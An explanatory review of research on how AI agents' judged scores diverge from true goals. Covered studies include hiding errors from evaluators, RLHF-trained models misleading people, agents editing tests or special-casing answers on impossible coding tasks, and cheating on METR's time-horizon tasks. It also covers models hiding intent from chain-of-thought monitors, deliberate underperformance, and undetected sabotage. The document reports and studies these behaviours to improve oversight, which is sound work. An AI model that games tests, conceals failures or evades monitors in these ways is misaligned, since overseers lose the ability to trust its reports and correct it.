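A person who gives feedback also returns a number for everything, including what they didn't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees an observation $o$ of what the agent did and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which course of events $s$ produced it. The evaluator then judges the agent by the average score $G$ over those possibilities. A training method that takes these judgements at face value pushes the agent toward the highest judged score,

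$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s)\Big],$$

instead of the highest true score $J(\pi)$.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. Suppose that installing an optional package succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, failure breaks something and is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. The log is empty if the agent doesn't try, or if it fails and hides the errors. Suppose also that the evaluator believes an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure.

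| What the agent does | True average score | Judged average score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the package alone | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tries, and shows any errors | −1 | −1 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | −1 | 1.7 |

Training on these judgements teaches the agent to attempt the task and hide any failure. Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't help. If she thinks an empty log hides a failure 90% of the time, hiding errors scores −0.7 and leaving the package alone scores −5.4, because she mainly penalises the agent that did nothing wrong.

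Lang and colleagues prove that whenever training on judged scores produces a policy worse than the truly best one, the trained policy leads the evaluator to overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), gives up some true score so that the evaluator underestimates it less (overjustification), or both. An agent that leaves the package alone but gives up 0.2 of its true score to write a long report proving it would be an example of overjustification. The proof starts from the fact that the judged score minus the true score equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a policy has a lower true score than the best one but a judged score at least as high, this difference is larger, so its overestimate must be higher or its underestimate lower.

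Designers can try to correct for this by working out what the evaluator believes and reinterpreting her feedback. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the target and sometimes can't. In the example, the designers can infer from her reaction to an empty log only that 90% of the value of doing nothing plus 10% of the value of a hidden failure comes to −0.6. Values of 0 and −6 fit, but so do −1 and 3, which would make a hidden failure better than doing nothing. If the designers can assume that a failure is equally bad whether or not anyone sees it, her reaction to visible failures fixes the value of a hidden failure at −6, which leaves 0 as the value of doing nothing.

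*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Lang and Patrick Forré, takes up this idea of modelling the evaluator's beliefs. It describes when ambiguity remains, and proposes using the internal representations of large AI models to imitate what evaluators believe, so that an exact model of those beliefs isn't needed. The authors call the proposal preliminary. It also needs a check that the representations track the evaluator's beliefs, including her mistaken ones.

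In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming tasks. With more time, they could have caught many of these errors, so the experiment shows the pressure toward deceptive inflation but not a case in which no evaluator could have known.

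Interference with an evaluator's view isn't always a sign of divergence, either. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Scott Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person must sometimes suppress observations to do its job best.

### Predicting an agent from its record

If nobody can see the target, studying the agent's choices in ordinary situations may not let a designer predict what it will do in new ones, because different beliefs can lead to the same choices.

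Suppose the light in a corridor is on 40% of days. A courier robot sets out whenever the light is on, and succeeds on 90% of its trips. When the light is off, it stays at its dock. It sets out only if it expects to succeed more than half the time. The owner plans to leave the light on permanently and wants to know whether the robot will go every day.

Two models of the world fit every choice the robot has ever made, but they lead to different choices when the light is always on. In the first, light helps the robot's camera, so the robot expects a 90% chance of success and will go. In the second, the light is on because staff are in the building, and the staff also open the doors. A permanent light is then no evidence that staff are there. They are there on 40% of days, and the robot expects to succeed on 90% of those, or 36% of days overall, so it will stay at its dock.

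More generally, let $x$ be the chance of success that the robot expects, with the light forced on, on days when it would have been off. The robot's overall expectation is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6\,x,$$

which lies between 0.36 and 0.96. A longer record makes the 40% and the 90% more precise, but it doesn't narrow this range. If the light had been on for 70% of days, the range would run from 0.63 to 0.93, and the owner could be sure that the robot would go whichever model it had.

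Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt derive bounds of this kind in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent's behaviour and ask what its past behaviour implies about its choices in environments where nobody has observed it. This assumption makes prediction easier, since an agent with no stable model could be even harder to predict. They present the bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone, but the bounds sometimes leave only one possible choice, as with the light that is on 70% of the time.

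### Assumptions that make the difference visible

The owner of the empty room can learn about her floor if she brings in something the log doesn't contain, such as a prior, which is a judgement, made before seeing any evidence, about which possibilities are more likely. A preference for simple explanations is a natural prior, but it may not be enough. A player who wants to win and picks the best moves makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and always picks the moves least likely to lose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show that a false description like the second can be about as simple as the true one.

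A more useful prior is that unseen things resemble seen ones. Neural networks make roughly this assumption when they generalise. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tested it with a robot that waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one, but saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, since plants on the right might need to stay dry. The network still predicted rewards equally well on both sides, with a ratio of unseen to seen error of 1.004, and the robot watered plants properly everywhere.

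The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one reduced the hidden reward by 1. The robot watered them about as often as it watered plants, and the error ratio rose above two billion. The ratio is so large because the network made almost no errors on the visible side. Nothing in the robot's feedback distinguished this failure from the earlier success. The researchers could calculate the ratios only because they had written the hidden rewards themselves.

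Caution helped in a third room, where the robot saw both plants and cacti on the left but met five unfamiliar kinds of plant on the right. With a single reward model, it watered one of these kinds about four times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the left. The researchers then trained 500 reward models and had the robot optimise for the most pessimistic of ten drawn at random. This robot watered that kind 19% as often and watered ordinary plants more. But no version of the robot watered two of the other unfamiliar kinds, which would have been a mistake if those plants had needed water.

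Checking that unseen cases resemble seen ones requires examining a sample of the unseen ones. If 59 randomly chosen unseen cases all turn out as predicted, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all unseen cases would not (the "rule of 59"). A sample chosen for convenience gives no such assurance, because the cases that defy prediction may be the ones that are inconvenient to examine.

Knowledge of causes can also help the owner tell the two rooms apart. If she knows that 100 grams of dust settle each day, she can infer that the floor is clean when the bin gains 100 grams a day. She could check this figure by collecting dust on trays in similar rooms that people do enter. The courier's owner could test whether the light matters by switching it on at random, which breaks any link between the light and the staff. That would show her what the light does, but not whether the robot's model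 matches this. To find out, she could let the robot see the light switched at random and watch what it does.

A new sensor addresses the problem most directly, because even one photograph of the space behind the cupboard helps distinguish the two rooms. The owner can check the camera's accuracy beforehand on floors whose condition she knows, but it is harder to check that the robot treats the photographed area like the rest of the floor. Random visits have the same weakness, because the robot may clean differently when it hears her coming. If it doesn't, and she looks in on 1% of nights for three years (about 11 visits) and finds the floor clean each time, she can be 95% confident that it is clean on at least 76% of nights.

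Examining the system's internals may reveal something that its behaviour doesn't. The robot's map might record that it pushed dust behind the cupboard, and the courier's program might contain a link between the light and the staff. Researchers can test a method for reading internals by building systems with known hidden facts or goals and seeing whether the method finds them, though a system that acquired its goals in some other way may store them differently. The method also can't find information the system doesn't have, so if the robot has no sensor that registers the dust it leaves behind, its internals will reveal no more about the floor than its log does.

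## Checking for divergence in practice

The owner of the empty room is worse off than most, because she can never see any of her floor. A company that trains an AI system to write software can at least examine some of the programs, write extra tests or read the system's working notes. Most of the recent evidence on how well such checks work therefore comes from coding, where the training score is usually whether a program passes its tests, while the target is a program that does what the user asked for.

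### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

If a task can't be done honestly, an agent that passes must have gamed the test. Similarly, if a score has a proven upper limit, any result above it must be false, as when AlphaEvolve's overlap scores came out impossibly high. Everyday tasks rarely have a proven limit, but researchers can deliberately break a task so that the highest honest score is zero.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a language model to rewrite the tests in two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in open-source Python projects. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong, so a test might require 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both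 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original human fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any test that either one passed. They let the agents read and edit the test files, but instructed them to follow the description and leave the tests alone.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test case and returned the answer needed to pass it.

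These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so passing under that prompt may only show which instruction the model prioritised. Letting agents flag a task for a human and quit also reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

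*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the puzzle half of the benchmark with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because every cheat Ghosh found was a special case written to fit one bad test, and a single special case can't satisfy two tests that contradict each other.

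Adding one sentence to the prompt made Sonnet cheat much less. On the same 60 one-off tasks, it cheated 22 times with the ordinary prompt, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 times when told "This session is recorded", and once when told not to special-case tests. Designers can easily add such sentences. However, a cheating rate measured when the model is told it is being observed may underestimate how often it cheats in unobserved work.

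The method works best for before-and-after comparisons that keep the tasks and prompts fixed. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that reward cheating, and its cheating rate on the impossible puzzles rose from 3% to 38%. Models they had first trained to follow written principles, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat.

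An impossible task can't show whether an agent would take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes this point and uses solvable, multi-step tasks instead. Tasks meant to be impossible must also really be impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks infeasible by removing necessary tools, and human checkers confirmed that more than 94% of a sample of 283 were infeasible. If the rest were solvable, an honest agent could score a few per cent. Impossible tasks also can't reveal divergence in a program that passes every test and breaks no rule but is useless to the person who asked for it.

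### A second measurement

Another way to check a score is to compare it with a measurement that the agent can't see or change. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a suite of 38 tasks, each with two scoring programs. The agent can read the first and, in some versions, edit it. The second runs in an isolated container and recomputes the result on data the agent has never had access to.

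*BAITBENCH* (2026) applies the same idea to prediction from tables of data, planting a shortcut in the public part of the data but not in the held-out part. Suppose the row number in a table of hospital patients reveals who was readmitted, but only in the public part. A program that uses the row number might score 95% on the public part and 60% on the held-out part, while one that ignores it might score 80% and 79%. The first program's large drop shows that it relied on the shortcut. If the row number revealed the answer in both parts, that program would score 95% on both and wrongly appear to be the better one.

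A second measurement catches only the errors that the two don't share. This limit also applied to the "gold" model in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

A narrower check records whether the agent accessed something it had no legitimate reason to access. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known weaknesses in environments built from 89 command-line tasks and logs any access to those weaknesses. Every logged access is real, but agents may also find weaknesses that nobody planted, so the reported rates are lower bounds.

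### Auditing the grader

The test itself may be at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's audit of a benchmark it had helped to create. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Most of these 82 had tests that required details missing from the problem description, such as the name of a function.

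If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so models had almost no room left for real improvement, and a somewhat higher score would have been suspicious. The flawed tasks had accidentally become impossible tasks, and OpenAI first noticed that its own models had seen the benchmark in training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every frontier model OpenAI then tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

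OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, and engineers in a separate review, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken.

The best models were passing about 587 tasks, or 80.3%. The engineers counted only 482 tasks without known faults, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on faulty tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of these, since they were the engineers' main complaint about roughly 69 tasks. That still leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were vague or misleading. A model might pass a few of those by luck or by guessing correctly what the maintainers wanted. Copying could also explain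 some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Where auditors look determines which faults they find. The first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that reject good work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for tests in the same benchmark that accept bad work. Its method generates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 problems and lowered the scores of the top five agents by 14.56 percentage points on average. Automatically written tests can also be too strict, so the method includes a step to guard against this. In the SWE-bench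 Pro audit, the reviewers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so their results don't show how many of the other 445 are broken.

A score of zero also needs auditing. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed honestly. Somebody had seen a reference solution pass for 85 of them. After further checks, 78 remained as candidates for sound but unsolved tasks. The rest might be broken, passable only by cheating, or unresolved, and a leaderboard would show the same 0% for all of them.

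### Detecting tampering when every measurement agrees

Several measurements can agree because the agent has interfered with all of them. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to study this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. The measurements always match the true outcome in a trusted set, but in an untrusted set they are sometimes all positive when the outcome is bad. The researchers call these cases fake positives. A detector has to separate them from real positives without access to the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

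In the simplest dataset, the text is a short Python program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the shine, the hardness and the printed contents. Of the untrusted training examples, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake positives, so one in five examples with all three measurements positive was fake.

The detectors used the internal activity of a language model that had learned to predict the measurements. One of the better methods starts from cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that a tampering attempt only partly worked. The method learns what such attempts look like inside the model, then searches for the same signs where all the measurements agree. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. On invented stories about an AI reporting its profits to an auditor, the best method was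 still far from perfect. On the fourth dataset, the task was to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, and none of the new methods did much to close the gap between the baselines and a detector trained on the true outcomes. This is discouraging because that dataset was the closest to a problem engineers face. The dataset contained little evidence of failed tampering, which the disagreement method relies on.

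*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) extends this work to a more general setting. A defender has a trained network and a trusted set of examples on which it behaves normally, and wants to know whether a new output comes from the same internal mechanisms as that normal behaviour. The method estimates how strongly two examples depend on the same parameters. It doesn't require a list of ways the network might misbehave, but if the trusted set already contains unnoticed bad behaviour, the defender will treat that behaviour as normal.

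### Reading transcripts and written reasoning

A person or another AI system can also read what the agent did. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the transcripts of runs that had passed impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where agents sometimes gave plausible reasons for what they had done. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a method that needs no definition of cheating. The method groups individual actions by similarity and looks for groups that are much more common in one set of runs than in another. When researchers used it to compare GPT-5's work on ordinary and impossible tasks, it revealed test editing and special-casing without anyone specifying them in advance. It would miss any cheat that was equally common in both sets.

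Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, a monitor that read this reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating in coding, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained the model too hard against the monitor, the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions. Other training can also affect how much cheating monitors miss. After Khursheed and colleagues had rewarded cheating, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with written principles than of the cheating by the original model.

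OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform without monitors detecting it, and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and stressed that most of these results came from adversarial tests. It concluded that auditing methods have to go beyond reading the chain of thought.

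The same overview reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, as it does in other OpenAI evaluations. But the flag count can't establish this if the flags depended on reasoning that has become harder to read. For example, if both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases for Sol but only 40 for Astra, the flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour.

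Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared Astra's design would encourage other companies to adopt and extend similar techniques until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping models' reasoning readable.

### Internal representations and hidden objectives

A model's internal activity may contain signs of cheating that its text doesn't. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracks a pattern of activity associated with a task going badly. In 85% of runs that ended in cheating, the pattern was stronger in the three turns before the cheat than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier. Given one run with cheating and one without, the run with cheating would show the larger rise 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

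This pattern is much too weak to use as an alarm. Of the runs without cheating, 73% at some point reached the level at which cheating runs cheat. If 100 runs in 1,000 involved cheating, an alarm set at that level would go off in about 657 of the 900 honest runs. Even if it caught every cheat, only 13% of its alarms would be correct. The pattern may help people choose which transcripts to read first, but it does not apply to a model that takes a shortcut while everything is going well.

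A hidden-objective audit tests whether people can discover what a model pursues when they don't know what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, including errors it had learned of only from documents, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew neither the objective nor the training then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included analysis of the model's internals, adversarial questioning and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. Outsiders who test a commercial model usually have the same limited access as the fourth team.

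AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extends this to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. An AI investigator's success depended a great deal on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. A success rate on these models therefore partly depends on the planting method, and may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident. Some tools that worked well by themselves also failed to help the investigator.

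### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It is not how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR gives the model more than a hundred software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then fits a curve to its successes and failures.

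When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same setup. In some tasks the model extracted information about hidden tests or answers instead of doing the work. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts. For a small example, suppose an agent faces ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails two and cheats on five:

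| Scoring of the cheating attempts | Success in the ten-task example | Estimated horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 60% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | 80% | over 270 hours | none given |

METR (2026) does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This is a sensible way to grade conduct, but using it to estimate ability assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Results from the impossible tasks give some reason to doubt that assumption, and suggest that agents may often cheat on work they could do. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on broken versions of easy tasks than on broken versions of hard ones. Ghosh found that 16 of 55 cheats came before the agent had run any tests, and that the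 number of consecutive failed test runs predicted cheating no better than chance.

Counting the attempts as successes makes the opposite assumption, that finding a hole in the test is as good as doing the task. It also produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving the attempts out isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from under two days to more than five years of work.

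METR concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for judging risk, but an estimate based partly on the trend can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

Cheating also makes models harder to compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. If newer models cheat more, changes in horizons over time will reflect changes in both ability and cheating under any fixed rule. METR could reduce the uncertainty by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, at least until the next model found new loopholes.

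METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's faults were so visible, because OpenAI had noticed and reported them. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post. They informally understood that OpenAI would review it only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

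### What a clean result is worth

A clean result is less informative when the check has a high miss rate, the share of real cases it fails to flag. In Ghosh's first experiment, a small model showed no concealed failure in 36 runs on impossible tasks. This puts the model's rate of concealed failure below about 8% with 95% confidence, assuming the check catches every case. If the check missed half of them, the bound would rise to about 16%.

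Estimating a miss rate requires cases where the truth is known, and the easiest way to get them is to plant failures. Ghosh tested a set of fixed rules for detecting cheating on 140 scripted cheats, many of them disguised, and the rules missed only one kind of cheat and one other case. On 55 cheats that the models came up with themselves, the rules caught 27. None of these were disguised, but many lacked the traces that the rules looked for.

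Suppose a developer believes that 20% of an agent's passes are cheats and wants to know how much a clean result should lower that figure. The rules also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. If the rules miss 10% of cheats, as a test with planted cheats might suggest, the chance that an unflagged pass is a cheat falls to 2.5%. If they miss 51%, the rate measured on natural cheats, it falls only to 11.5%. The clean result looks the same in both cases, so the developer could be wrong about the remaining risk by a factor of more than four.

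Impossible tasks are useful here because they provide natural failures with known labels. A language model that judged the same 55 cheats caught all of them, so its miss rate on similar cases is probably below 5.3%. It is much less certain which other cases are similar enough for that bound to apply. The judge did equally well when it read only the agents' final reports, because every agent admitted to the special case when asked for a report. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. A judge that reads only reports might catch very few cheats by a model that didn't admit to them. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested missed at most 14% of cheats on puzzles and at least 35% on larger projects, so even a miss rate measured on natural failures may not hold for harder work.

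A second check helps if it misses different cheats from the first. Two checks that each miss 20% of cheats would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same ones. A judge that reads the agent's own transcript can't see what is missing from it, so Ghosh recommends giving judges a signed record stored where the agent can't edit it.

A developer who retrains a model until it passes a check can no longer rely on that check's old miss rate, because the training may have removed either the fault or only the signs of it that the check detects. One check is therefore worth keeping out of training. Its miss rate stays meaningful as long as nobody uses its results to decide which model to keep.
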